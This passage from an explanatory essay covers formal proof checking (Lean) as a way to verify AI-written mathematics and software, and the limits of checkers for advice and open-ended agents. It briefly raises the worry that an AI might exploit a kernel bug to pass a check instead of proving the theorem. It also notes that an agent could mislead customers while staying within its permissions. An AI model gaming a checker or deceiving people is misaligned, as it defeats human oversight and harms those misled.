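Proof checkers extend this idea to mathematics. In the language Lean, an author writes a theorem and a proof in which every step must follow fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. People can inspect the kernel even if they cannot see how the author produced the proof.

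On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They had established four things:

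1. The formal statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof was valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, all accepted it.

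*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules. One independent checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Mathematicians still have to explain the proof's new ideas, but they can know that the theorem is true before they do. This is close to software independence, because working checkers would catch any error by the AI before it affected the result.

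Proof checkers can have bugs too, and in 2026 AI became very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) refers to two reviews of kernel faults in August alone. Such a fault can let a kernel accept a false proof. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

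Lean's developers responded by verifying a checker. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude models wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche still depends partly on that kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler could also affect con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. N-version programming relied on similar reasoning, but its separate programs had no proofs.

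Experts must also read the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

*a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>*

when *n* is 3 or more. If someone types this into Lean for "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little damage, since no valid proof of the false statement exists. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

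Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Even when the code does state the theorem, the statement can be very long. In one formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem of algebra, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

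Engineers can expect more trouble with specifications than mathematicians have, because mathematicians state things more exactly than almost anyone. Ammann predicts that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. ARIA is funding tools to help people examine both.

### Which work a checker can judge

The obvious next use is software, where an AI can write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a proof-checking kernel can reject the program if the proof fails. CompCert's proof took experts years, and proofs that took much less work would make the method practical for more ordinary software. AI-assisted translation from C to Rust already uses a weaker version of the method, with a strict compiler and tests in place of a full proof.

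This approach can also change which software people run. A company that passes every invoice through a language model relies on an opaque system each time. If the model instead writes an invoice program once and a checker verifies it, the company runs only analyzable code. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss replacing neural networks this way, either throughout a system or in its most important parts. Deep learning would lose some of its uses, but developers would depend on it more than ever to write the replacements.

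| Task | What a checker can establish | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what they intended |
| Program with a formal specification | The program meets the specification for every input | Whether the specification is right and the hardware behaves as assumed |
| Control of a reservoir | The level stays within limits in the world model | Whether the model matches the real reservoir |
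| Medical or legal advice | Doses are within set limits, or cited cases exist | Whether the advice suits this person |
| Open-ended work by an agent | The agent used only permitted accounts and tools | Whether its permitted actions do harm |

Like the pneumonia predictions, advice is hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without it. Open-ended agents are even harder to check. An agent that answers a company's letters can mislead a customer while staying within its permissions, because the harm comes from what its words lead the customer to believe.

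A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work the most capable AI could still do if people used it only where they could formally verify the results. It could be a small fraction of office work and still include much of the software that controls power, water and communications. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep using unchecked models for everything else.

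A checker also offers no protection when someone runs a model without it. To address this, Russell proposes *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s. Computers would refuse to run any program that did not come with a proof of its safety, and the hardware would check the proof. This would require chipmakers to build such machines, customers to accept them, and someone to decide what the proof must show.
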